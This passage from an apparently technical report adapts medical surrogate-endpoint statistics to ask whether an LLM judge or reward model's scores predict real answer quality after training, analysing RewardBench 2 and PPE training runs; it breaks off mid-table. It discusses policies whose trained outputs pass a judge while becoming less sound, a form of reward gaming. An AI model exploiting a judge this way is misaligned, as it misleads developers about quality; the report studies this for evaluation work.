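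If background characteristics matter, both conditions must hold for every combination of them. These conditions are weaker than the capture criterion because they allow training to improve answers in ways the judge doesn't detect, and rule out only changes for the worse. The example violates them in one place, where the share of passed answers that are sound drops from 90% to 65%.

### The proportion explained

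The capture criterion is hard to confirm, because it says that an effect is exactly zero. A study may find no significant effect of treatment after adjusting for the surrogate simply because it is too small. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate explains:

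$$PE=1-\frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of treatment on $T$, and $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for $S$. $PE$ is 1 if adjustment removes the whole effect and 0 if it removes none of it.

In the example, $\beta$ is −6 points. The remaining effect is −25 points among passed answers and 0 among failed ones. Over both policies, 70% of answers pass, so weighting the two effects by that rate gives $\beta_S$ = 0.7 × (−25) + 0.3 × 0 = −17.5 points. The proportion explained is then

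$$PE=1-\frac{-17.5}{-6}\approx-1.9$$

The figure of −190% is calculated correctly, even though a true proportion cannot be negative. It is negative because the higher pass rate should have improved soundness, so adjusting for it makes the harm look larger. $PE$ can also exceed 1, when adjustment reverses the sign of the effect. $PE$ is a true proportion only if the part of the effect associated with the surrogate and the remaining part have the same sign.

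The figure also depends on the weights. It is −1.5 with the pass rate from before training and −2.3 with the pass rate from afterwards. Freedman and colleagues would not have calculated it here, because they first test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of treatment differs between levels of the surrogate, and stop if they find one. The difference between −25 and 0 is about six standard errors, so the developer would reject the surrogate at this step.

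Even without an interaction, the estimate is usually too imprecise to be useful. Freedman and colleagues applied it to a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men. Adjusting for cholesterol halved the drug's estimated effect on heart disease, so $PE$ was about 50%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%. They calculated that the treatment effect should be at least four times its standard error to give a good chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half of it. If we treat the two sets of answers in the example as separate samples, the 6-point fall is only 2.7 times its standard error. Reaching four times would take about 2,100 labelled answers from each policy.

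Buyse and Molenberghs point out that this problem is built into the method. If researchers could easily measure the effect on the true endpoint that precisely, they would not need a surrogate. They suggest replacing $PE$ with two quantities, the association between $S$ and $T$ within each arm and the ratio of the effect on $T$ to the effect on $S$. In the example, the association is positive and strong. The odds of soundness are 36 times as high for a passed answer as for a failed one before training, and 7 times as high afterwards. But the ratio of effects is −6/20, or −0.3, which has the wrong sign. $PE$ combines both kinds of information in one number, which makes it hard to tell where the problem is.

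### When a consistent judge fails the test

The capture criterion can also reject a judge that works well. The previous section's ideal judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both policies, because it would then shrink the true difference without reversing it. But if such a judge makes any mistakes, it fails the criterion whenever training changes soundness.

Before training, the judge in the example has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 84%. Suppose instead that training had really raised soundness to 76% without changing either rate. Because more answers would be sound overall, the share of sound answers would rise from 90% to 95% among passes and from 20% to 33% among fails. The capture criterion would fail and $PE$ would be only 0.47, even though the judge would measure both policies equally well and correctly show an improvement.

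This happens because Prentice's criterion suits a surrogate through which treatment acts, such as the amount of virus in the blood. The outcome should then depend on the surrogate in the same way under every treatment. A judge's verdict measures the answer, so it is more reasonable to expect the verdict to depend on soundness in the same way whichever policy wrote the answer. Both conditions can hold only if the judge is perfect or training has no effect on soundness.

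For a judge, the direction of the failure therefore matters more than the failure itself. If passed answers have become more reliable, the policy may have improved while the judge's accuracy stayed the same. If they have become less reliable while the pass rate has risen, something has gone wrong. In the original example, specificity falls from 84% to 36%, so the judge passes most of the trained policy's bad answers. It passes 80% of all the trained policy's answers, but would have passed about 56% with its earlier accuracy.

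### Direct and indirect effects

Testing Prentice's criteria means comparing answers that received the same verdict, but those answers may differ in other ways. Suppose the judge used to pass mainly answers to easy questions and now also passes answers to hard ones. Part of the fall in soundness among passed answers would then come from the change in questions rather than from worse answers. Randomising the treatment does not prevent this, because the verdict comes after the treatment. In *Hard, harder, hardest*, Wolfson and Henn (2014) call this kind of confounding a central obstacle to evaluating surrogates and compare two families of causal methods that try to address it.

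One of them, mediation analysis, splits the effect of treatment into a part that passes through the surrogate and a part that does not. Write $S(z)$ for the verdict an answer would get under treatment $z$, and $T(z,s)$ for its soundness if one could also set the verdict to $s$. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=E\big[T(1,S(0))\big]-E\big[T(0,S(0))\big]$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=E\big[T(1,S(1))\big]-E\big[T(1,S(0))\big]$$

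The direct effect is the change in soundness that training would cause if every verdict stayed as it was before training. The indirect effect is the further change due to changed verdicts, and the two sum to the total effect. Taking the observed rates in the example at face value, the direct effect is 0.6 × (−25) = −15 points and the indirect effect is 0.2 × (65 − 20) = +9 points, for a total of −6. Dividing the indirect effect by the total gives −1.5, which is the proportion explained when the weight is the pass rate from before training. Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005) examine this connection between the two methods in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate*.

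Taking the rates at face value requires assuming that $S$ and $T$ have no unmeasured common cause. Question difficulty is an obvious common cause, though the developer could measure it. The standard analysis also assumes that treatment does not affect any common cause of $S$ and $T$. This is clearly false for a judge, because training changes the text of the answer, and that text determines both the verdict and the answer's soundness.

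A more basic objection is that changing a verdict from fail to pass after the policy has written the answer would not change the answer's soundness. If "setting the verdict" is taken literally, then, the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is the full −6 points. The phrase could instead mean editing the answer until the judge passes it, but the effect on soundness would then depend on whether the editor corrected a factual error or merely added headings. Wolfson and Henn report a similar criticism in medicine, where researchers often have no plausible way to set a biomarker to a chosen value.

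Verdicts given during training do change the policy. A developer could replace some of them with human verdicts, retrain and measure the difference in soundness. That would be a useful experiment on the reward, but it would not show that the verdict on a finished answer is a good surrogate.

### Principal stratification

In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed a method that does not require anyone to set the surrogate. It groups questions by the pair of verdicts their answers would get before and after training, $S(0)$ and $S(1)$. Training does not change which group, or principal stratum, a question belongs to, so the group is like a characteristic the question had from the start. Comparing soundness before and after training within a group therefore gives a causal effect.

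For a good surrogate, treatment should have no effect on the outcome in groups where it has no effect on the surrogate. Wolfson and Henn give the usual version of this requirement, average causal necessity:

$$P\big(T(1)=1\mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big)=P\big(T(0)=1\mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big)\quad\text{for every } s$$

A companion requirement, average causal sufficiency, is that a large enough effect on the surrogate always comes with some effect on the outcome.

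In medicine, each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can observe both $S(0)$ and $S(1)$. Suppose the developer had only the totals in the example. Between 200 and 400 questions could have gone from fail to pass, depending on how many went the other way. Researchers often fill such gaps by assuming monotonicity, which here means that training never turns a pass into a fail. Then exactly 200 questions went from fail to pass, and 600 passed both times. Of those 600, 540 had sound answers before training and at most 520 did afterwards, so causal necessity fails. But the data cannot confirm monotonicity, and without it the totals are compatible with no change at all among questions that passed both times.

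### Rerunning the model from a checkpoint

Unlike a doctor, a developer can observe $S(0)$, $S(1)$, $T(0)$ and $T(1)$ together. Both versions of the policy are saved as checkpoints (copies of the model's weights), so both can answer the same question. The counts below are one possible result for the 1,000 questions, with the same totals as before.

| Verdict before → after training | Questions | Sound before | Sound after |
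|---|---|---|---|
| Pass → pass | 550 | 500 | 440 |
| Fail → pass | 250 | 50 | 80 |
| Pass → fail | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Fail → fail | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 560 |

Monotonicity is false, since 50 questions went from pass to fail, but the developer no longer needs it. Among the 550 questions that passed both times, training removed 60 sound answers without changing any verdict, so causal necessity fails. The 250 questions that went from fail to pass gained only 30 sound answers. The developer could read some of the answers in each row to see what had changed.

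Pairing also reveals harm that averages can hide. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* shows that several well-known criteria, including VanderWeele's, cannot rule out a paradox for individuals because they concern whole populations. A developer who has both labels for each question can count the questions where the verdict improved but the answer went from sound to unsound.

These pairs are inexact because a language model's output is usually partly random. The same checkpoint may give a sound answer on one run and an unsound one on the next, so some of the 50 reversals might have occurred without any training. Running the starting policy twice would show how many reversals to expect by chance. The developer could also draw perhaps 20 answers per question from each checkpoint and compare pass rates rather than single verdicts. Switching off the randomness gives one fixed answer per question,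 but not necessarily one that users would see.

Other standard assumptions also become easier to meet. Both policies answer the same questions, so no difference between the two groups of "patients" can bias the comparison. Wolfson and Henn also assume no interference, meaning that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This holds for test questions that the policy answers separately and never trains on, but not for training questions, because training on one changes the weights that produce the answers to all the others.

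Their consistency assumption links the observed outcome to the treatment a unit received, which in practice requires "training on this judge" to be a single well-defined treatment. But two runs from the same checkpoint can produce different policies if they use the training data in different orders. The 1,000 answers after training all come from one run, so their standard error, however small, measures uncertainty about that run's policy and not about what training on the judge usually produces. To learn about the judge, the developer has to repeat the training several times with different random seeds.

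Rerunning does not make the verdict a cause of soundness, so mediation analysis still doesn't work. Rerunning also does not answer Pearl's objection in *Principal Stratification* (2011). He argues that principal strata describe what happened in a study where researchers observed both the surrogate and the outcome, whereas a surrogate has to predict the outcome later, under new conditions, when only the surrogate is available. If conditions never changed, an ordinary correlation would be enough. According to Pearl, a variable can pass the principal stratification test and be useless for prediction under new conditions, or fail it and predict well.

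In the example, the developer labelled all 2,000 answers and found that soundness had fallen, so the surrogate was unnecessary for that comparison. The next training run may use a different judge, a different base model or more optimisation. Whether a rise in the pass rate would then predict a rise in soundness depends on how the effects on the pass rate and soundness vary from one run to another, and a single comparison gives only one pair of effects.

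## Testing the surrogate across many training runs

A single comparison gives one point on a graph of the effect on the true endpoint against the effect on the surrogate, and a line of any slope can pass through one point. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) describes this problem in ovarian cancer research. In two large trials, patients who took three drugs instead of two went longer before their cancer progressed. The estimated effect on survival was 0.65 times the effect on progression, both on a logarithmic scale. To use that ratio to predict another treatment's survival benefit, a researcher would have to assume that the ratio is always the same, and that a treatment with no effect on progression has no effect on survival. One pair of effects can't test either assumption.

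They combined many trials and checked whether those with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the true endpoint. A developer can do the same with training comparisons.

### The two-stage method

The first stage estimates both effects in every trial:

$$S_{ij}=\mu_{Si}+\alpha_i Z_{ij}+\varepsilon_{Sij},\qquad T_{ij}=\mu_{Ti}+\beta_i Z_{ij}+\varepsilon_{Tij}$$

Here $i$ is the trial and $j$ the patient, or the output in a training comparison. As before, $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true endpoint. Each trial has its own baselines ($\mu_{Si}$ and $\mu_{Ti}$), its own effect on the surrogate ($\alpha_i$) and its own effect on the true endpoint ($\beta_i$). The second stage asks how well $\alpha_i$ predicts $\beta_i$ across trials. The full model also lets the baselines help with the prediction, but in the simplest version the answer is

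$$R^2_{\text{trial}}=\frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\,d_{bb}}$$

where $d_{aa}$ and $d_{bb}$ are the variances of the two effects across trials and $d_{ab}$ is their covariance. This trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the true endpoint that a straight line through the effects on the surrogate accounts for. It is 1 if every trial lies exactly on the line.

The leftover terms $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ give a separate measure, the individual-level association, which is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients in the same trial who received the same treatment. For a judge's score, it measures whether, among outputs from the same policy, those with higher scores are also better. Judge-human agreement does not vary between outputs, so only the trial-level measure applies to it.

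The method needs a fair number of trials. Buyse and colleagues had four ovarian cancer trials, which was too few, so they divided the two large ones by hospital and obtained 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. A developer who needs more data points should plan on more training runs. Dividing one training comparison into 50 topics would not be an adequate substitute, because the same two policies would answer the questions on every topic, and an accident of one training run could affect all 50 points.

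### The surrogate threshold effect

A developer choosing between two judges has to predict the result of one new comparison, so they need to know how large an improvement in the surrogate is enough. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the predicted effect on the true endpoint is above zero at a stated level of confidence. Even a high R² doesn't provide this minimum. The 3.18% increase in hip density from the SABRE project is a surrogate threshold effect.

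Schultzberg gives a formula for the case where the effects follow a normal distribution across trials and have a positive covariance:

$$\alpha^{*}=\bar\alpha+\big(z\sqrt{v}-\bar\beta\big)\frac{A}{d_{ab}},\qquad A=d_{aa}+\sigma^2,\qquad v=d_{bb}-\frac{d_{ab}^2}{A}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ are the averages of the two effects over past trials, $\sigma$ is the standard error of the surrogate effect in the new trial, and $z$ is 1.28 for 90% confidence. The quantity $v$ is the uncertainty about the true effect that remains after measuring the surrogate effect.

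In an invented customer support example, past product changes raised the judge's score by 0.5 points on average, with a variance of 4, and raised the share of problems truly resolved by 0.05 points, with a variance of 0.09. R² is 0.6, and the standard error of a new change's measured effect on the judge's score is 1 point. The new change must then raise the judge's score by at least 2.94 points for us to be 90% confident that it helps customers. A change that raises the score by 2 points would probably help them, but it falls short of that threshold. The threshold would be 1.85 points if R² were 0.9, and 4.84 if it were 0.3. With R² at 0.6, halving the standard error would lower the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36.

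### Cut-offs and disputes over them

Health bodies disagree about how strong the trial-level relationship has to be. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) proposes limits on the correlation R, rather than R², for assessing cancer treatments in Germany. A correlation of at least 0.85 can prove a surrogate valid if the validation study is reliable and the lower confidence limit is also at least 0.85. A correlation of 0.7 or less proves the surrogate invalid. Between these limits, the surrogate's validity is unclear, but a treatment can still pass if the whole confidence interval for its effect on the surrogate lies above the surrogate threshold effect.

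Squaring these limits gives R² values of 0.72 and 0.49. The SABRE researchers' threshold for a strong surrogate, an R² of 0.65, corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, which falls in IQWiG's unclear range.

Even a high estimated correlation can miss the requirement on the confidence limit when there are few trials. With ten trials, an estimate of 0.95 has a lower 95% limit of about 0.80. With an estimate of 0.90, it would take about 86 trials for the lower limit to reach 0.85, even if every trial measured its effects perfectly. IQWiG reviewed 15 publications on surrogates in colon cancer and 6 in breast cancer, and found a high correlation with overall survival only for disease-free survival in early colon cancer. The studies behind that result were too unreliable to count as proof.

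*Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQWiG is the only agency of its kind with a minimum numerical threshold. Technical guidance for NICE, the English body, suggests that a threshold may be unnecessary and that assessors should look at the predicted benefit and its uncertainty. IQWiG concedes that no threshold is generally accepted.

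NICE's approach suits the choice of a judge better, since R² depends on how much the trials differ. A set of trials that includes some terrible treatments can have a high R² even if the surrogate is useless for choosing between two good ones. But predictions depend on the statistical model. *A Comparison of the Performance of 6 Surrogacy Models* (2025) fitted several models to the same 34 cancer trials and obtained surrogate threshold effects from 0.413 to 0.906. If these are hazard ratios, as is usual in oncology, a treatment would have to cut the rate of surrogate events by 59% under the strictest model but by only 9% under the most lenient. In a second set of 14 trials, where the association was stronger, the range was narrower, from 0.696 to 0.887.

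### Passing one test and failing the other

Even if the judge's verdict carries the whole effect of training within every comparison, as tested in the previous section, effects on the verdict may not predict effects on quality across training runs, so this second test is still needed. Effects on the verdict can also predict effects on quality when the verdict doesn't carry the whole effect. Schultzberg proves both points by constructing an example of each.

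In the first example, trial $i$ works like this:

$$S=\delta_i Z+\text{noise},\qquad T=\frac{c_i}{\delta_i}\,S+\text{noise}$$

Before each trial, one coin toss sets $\delta_i$ to 1 or 2 and another sets $c_i$ to −1 or 1. Treatment affects the true endpoint $T$ only through the surrogate $S$, so Prentice's capture criterion holds in every trial. Treatment changes $S$ by $\delta_i$, and each unit of change in $S$ changes $T$ by $c_i/\delta_i$, a rate that varies from trial to trial. The effect on $T$ is therefore $(c_i/\delta_i)\times\delta_i=c_i$. Because the coin tosses are independent, knowing the effect on $S$ doesn't help predict the effect on $T$, or even its sign.

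This is an extreme case, because in half the trials a higher surrogate goes with a worse outcome. A developer with labels from one of those trials would see that the judge preferred bad outputs. Without such reversals, an improvement in the surrogate would predict the direction of the effect in this model, but it might not predict the size.

In the second example, treatment changes both endpoints by the same amount, with separate noise:

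$$S=\delta_i Z+\text{noise},\qquad T=\delta_i Z+\text{other noise}$$

The effect on the surrogate now equals the effect on the true endpoint in every trial, so trial-level surrogacy is perfect. But the capture criterion fails because the surrogate is only a noisy indication of what treatment did to each patient, so knowing which treatment a patient received still helps predict the outcome.

The second example is more realistic for judges. It resembles the consistent judge from the previous section, which failed the capture criterion but measured both policies equally well.

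### Noise in the effects

Both effects in every trial are estimates, and errors in them make the relationship look weaker than it is. If the errors in the two effects are independent, the R² that a developer calculates from the raw estimates tends towards

$$\kappa_S\,\kappa_T\,R^2_{\text{trial}},\qquad \kappa_S=\frac{d_{aa}}{d_{aa}+V_S},\qquad \kappa_T=\frac{d_{bb}}{d_{bb}+V_T}$$

where $V_S$ and $V_T$ are the average squared standard errors. The factors $\kappa_S$ and $\kappa_T$ are reliabilities, the shares of the observed variation that are real. In the customer support example, the real variance in surrogate effects is 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability is 0.8. For the true endpoint, the real variance is 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then shows up as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a developer might discard a fairly good surrogate.

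The remedy is to subtract the variance due to noise from each raw variance. The raw variances are 5 and 0.18, and the squared covariance is 0.216, so the uncorrected squared correlation is 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24. Noise accounts for 1 of the first variance and 0.09 of the second, and subtracting these amounts gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 trials, this correction removed most of the bias, although the corrected figures varied more between simulations.

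Sometimes the relationship is weak even after the correction. Schultzberg applied the method to 183 headline tests from the website Upworthy, using a language model to judge how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The reliabilities were good, at 0.93 for the judge and 0.74 for clicks, the true endpoint, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The surrogate threshold effect at 90% confidence was 134 points, on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 100. More precise measurement would not have made the judge's scores a good predictor of clicks. This isn't surprising, because clarity and clicks are different goals.

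Noise can also make a surrogate look better than it is. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that ignoring the uncertainty in each trial's estimates may bias the results in the surrogate's favour. This can happen when the errors in the two endpoints are correlated. In Schultzberg's simulations, a true R² of 0.60 appeared as 0.86 when the correlation was 0.3, and as 0.98 when it was 0.5.

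When a judge and human auditors score the same outputs, their scores are likely to share errors. If the policy happens to get easy prompts, both scores go up. A lucky training run also raises both, because it improves the policy itself. Using separate prompts for the judge and the auditors solves the first problem, and repeating the training run with different random seeds reduces the second. Judge-human agreement is less exposed to these shared errors because developers measure it before the policy exists.

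Bujkiewicz and colleagues therefore consider ordinary regression of one set of effects on the other unsuitable for evaluating surrogates. They recommend models that account for the errors in both effects and for the correlation between those errors. Even a suitable model gives unreliable estimates when there are few trials. In the simulations of *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026), which used 10, 20 or 30 trials, estimates of trial-level R² tended to be too high when the true association was weak and too low when it was strong.

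### Pooling different kinds of intervention

The quickest way to get more trials is to combine different kinds, but this can create a relationship between the effects on the judge's score and on the true endpoint that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose a company has made many small prompt changes and replaced its model several times. The prompt changes shift both the judge's score and the true endpoint by an average of −3, and the model replacements shift both by an average of +3. Within each group, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1.

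Pooling adds the difference between the groups to the covariance and to both variances. The covariance is then 9 and each variance is 10, so the pooled R² is 81/100 = 0.81, even though R² is zero within each group. The judge's scores distinguish model replacements from prompt changes, but the company already knows which is which, and it can't use the scores to tell which of two prompt changes is better. Schultzberg concludes that developers must define the intervention class before they estimate R², and should not pool across classes.

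Buyse and colleagues viewed variety more favourably, arguing that the relationship between the effects is more trustworthy if it stays constant across different patients and treatments. The two positions are compatible as long as someone checks that the relationship is constant, for example by fitting a separate line to each class. In medicine it often isn't. Bujkiewicz and colleagues note that a surrogate may work in trials against a placebo but not in trials against another active drug, and that several health bodies advise against applying a surrogate relationship to other treatments.

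*A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) offers a compromise between pooling all treatment classes and analysing each one alone. The method estimates a separate relationship for each class but also uses data from similar classes, which helps when a class has few trials. According to Bujkiewicz and colleagues, such models need a relatively large number of trials from at least three classes.

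### RewardBench 2

Few published experiments train enough policies on different judges for this kind of test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained 17 policies. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. On most prompts, a reward model must score the one good answer above three others, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

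They first tested 113 reward models with best-of-N. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. That figure is partly due to using a fairly weak model to write the answers. The researchers also tried stronger models, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the selection revealed little about the reward model.

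They then used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT on 17 of the reward models, and measured each resulting policy by its average score on nine benchmarks. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 before this training. In the table, "Tulu" and "Skywork" are two collections of preference pairs. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection.

| Reward model | Built from | Preference data | Accuracy | Score after PPO | Best-of-N score |
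|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu RL | Both | 68.5 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| 2 | Tulu SFT | Both | 68.0 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Tulu RL | Both | 64.9 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 4 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 5 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| 6 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
| 7 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| 8 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| 9 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
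| 10 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 41.4 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| 11 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 22.1 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| 12 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| 13 | Llama Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| 14 | Llama Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| 15 | Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| 16 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| 17 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

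The researchers made models 10 to 12 deliberately bad by training them on data with flipped preferences. Malik and colleagues call models 1 to 12 "on-policy", meaning that they come from the same lineage as the policy and learned from similar prompts. This differs from using "on-policy" to mean the policy's own outputs.

The most accurate reward model, number 13, improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Number 11, whose accuracy was below chance, improved it by 0.1. The best policy came from number 8, which was 17 points less accurate than number 13.

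### Correlations that change sign

We can treat these runs as trials by picking any one reward model as judge A and comparing each of the others with it. The choice of judge A doesn't affect the correlation, because the comparison subtracts one constant from every accuracy and another from every policy score. The correlations below are new calculations from the scores in the table, and Malik and colleagues don't report them.

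| Reward models included | Number | Accuracy and PPO score | Accuracy and best-of-N score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | +0.72 | +0.91 |
| All except number 12 | 16 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
| All except the three bad ones (10–12) | 14 | −0.72 | +0.65 |
| Same lineage and similar prompts (1–12) | 12 | +0.88 | +0.93 |
| The same, without the three bad ones (1–9) | 9 | −0.26 | +0.71 |
| Different lineage or prompts (13–17) | 5 | −0.94 | +0.97 |

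With all 17 reward models, accuracy seems to predict the result of PPO fairly well (R² = 0.51). Without the three bad ones, the correlation is just as strong in the opposite direction, but R² alone doesn't show the reversal because it barely changes, to 0.52.

Reward model 12 has a large influence on the first figure, accounting for 86% of the covariance between accuracy and PPO score. It chose the right answer only 6% of the time, and PPO on its scores lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. This confirms that training on a judge that prefers bad answers makes a policy worse, but developers don't need a benchmark to avoid such a judge.

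The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest difference in accuracy between two reward models for which the 95% prediction interval for the difference in PPO score excludes zero. Even if one accepts the line through all 17 data points, this threshold is about 65 points. The largest gap in the table, 66.5 points between numbers 12 and 13, exceeds it, and the more accurate reward model did produce the better policy. For best-of-N, the threshold is about 26 points. Both thresholds are rough because they assume normally distributed errors, which is doubtful when one data point is so extreme.

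The negative correlation among the 14 better reward models comes mostly from mixing two classes. Models 13 to 17 are more accurate on average than models 1 to 9 (69.4% against 60.6%), but they produced worse policies (56.4 against 60.1). This difference between the classes accounts for 83% of the negative covariance. The same effect appears in Schultzberg's pooling example, except that here it creates a negative relationship. A developer who concluded from the −0.72 that accuracy is harmful would make the same mistake as one who relied on the +0.72.

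### Lineage and training prompts

Some of the reward models differ in only one part of their recipe, so comparing them is more informative than the correlations. Reward models 2, 13 and 14 used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Model 2 started from Tulu SFT, the same model as the policy, while the other two started from Llama Instruct. The Llama versions were about 4 points more accurate, but their policies scored 55.8 and 54.5, compared with 60.4 for model 2's policy. Models 4 and 15 also differ only in the starting model, and again the Llama version was more accurate (69.5% against 60.0%) but produced a worse policy (56.4 against 59.5).

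Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but differ in their later training. Malik and colleagues repeated PPO with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

The preference data mattered too, though less. Numbers 2 and 17 both started from Tulu SFT with the same settings, but number 17 was trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. It was 2.2 points less accurate than number 2, and its policy scored 1.9 points lower. The lower score could be due to the unfamiliar prompts, the lower accuracy, or both. Number 4, which was trained only on the Tulu data, is a better comparison. It was 5.8 points less accurate than number 17, yet its policy scored 1 point higher.

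A difference in lineage did not hurt performance in best-of-N. The three Llama-based reward models were the best of all 17 at choosing among finished answers, although the answers came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from. These reward models could therefore identify good answers from this policy, at least before PPO changed it. Best-of-N results would have been a poor guide to PPO results even with the same reward models and starting policy, so the intervention class has to specify how the developer will use the judge as well as how the judge was made.

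Among the nine good reward models of the same lineage, accuracy made almost no difference. It ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%, but every policy scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation was −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.79 to +0.49, which is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. Malik and colleagues describe the similar scores as saturation, meaning that PPO reaches about the same result once a reward model is reasonably good.

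This resembles surrogates that work when a drug is compared with a placebo but not when it is compared with another active drug. Higher accuracy predicts a better policy when the alternative is a judge trained on flipped preferences. Within the lineage, this holds even without reward model number 12, as the other 11 still have a correlation of +0.88. But developers usually choose between decent judges, and these runs show no sign that accuracy helps there.

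### How much 17 runs can establish

Noise might be hiding a weak relationship among the nine. Their policies' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.39 points, so if repeating a run with a different random seed typically moved its score by 0.3 points, noise would account for about 60% of the variance. Malik and colleagues don't give standard errors for these scores, so nobody can apply Schultzberg's correction to them. The correlations above are also of the simple kind that Bujkiewicz and colleagues consider too crude for validating a surrogate. They are more useful for showing that a relationship is fragile than for establishing that one exists.

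The runs are also less independent than separate clinical trials. All 17 started from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and used the same PPO prompts, and the reward models came from two collections of preference data. A peculiarity of that policy would affect every run, so the experiment can't show whether lineage matters as much for a larger policy or for one that starts from Llama Instruct.

Another difficulty is that the lineage explanation seems to have come from these same runs. Schultzberg's rule is to define the classes before seeing the results, because a researcher who looks for groups afterward can usually find some that fit. The matched comparisons make the lineage effect believable, but the correlation of −0.94 comes from five reward models that the paper grouped for two different reasons, and it is not a sound basis for prediction.

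Each PPO score comes from the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of settings. This is a reasonable way to measure how good a policy a reward model can produce, but it hides the effect of training for too long. If a policy trained with a less accurate reward model reached 60 points and then declined quickly, while one trained with a more accurate reward model stayed at 60, both would have the same score. Accuracy could therefore matter more for the risk of overtraining than the table suggests.

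The true endpoint is also narrow. It is an average over nine benchmarks that measure abilities, so policies with the same average might still differ in honesty or in how they behave under pressure. RewardBench 2 accuracy also isn't quite a measure of judge-human agreement, because many of its labels record whether an answer is correct or follows an instruction, and language models or programs helped assign them.

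A better measure of agreement with human preferences is the human preference part of another benchmark, PPE, which uses votes from Chatbot Arena. Malik and colleagues list these scores for the same 17 reward models. Their correlation with the PPO scores, also calculated for this report, is +0.89 for all 17 models, −0.29 without the three bad ones, and +0.12 for the nine good ones of the same lineage. Number 10, one of the bad models, was trained on flipped preferences but still scored 62.2 on the human votes, higher than four of those nine. The policy trained with it finished more than 3 points below the policies trained with each of the nine.

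## What training experiments have found

Other researchers have compared policies trained on different judges, using different optimisation methods and measures of true quality from those in RewardBench 2. In one experiment, people tended to prefer the policies trained on judges that agreed with people more often. In others, a judge's accuracy predicted little about the quality of the trained policy, or more accurate judges produced worse policies.

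### Nine judges and 12,190 votes

The best evidence for relying on agreement comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), includes 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users, each comparing two models' answers to the user's own prompt. A judge's accuracy on this part is the share of votes it reproduces, excluding ties, so it directly measures agreement with humans. Another part tests whether a judge prefers correct answers to incorrect ones in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

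To test whether these scores predict training results, the researchers trained a policy on each of nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the answers, and its highest-scoring answer became the preferred output for DPO. The rejected output was an answer further down its ranking, at a randomly drawn position that was the same for every reward model. The nine policies therefore differed only in the reward model that had chosen their training pairs. For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared these policies with one another and with a few unmodified models, without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

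| Judge | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of its policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
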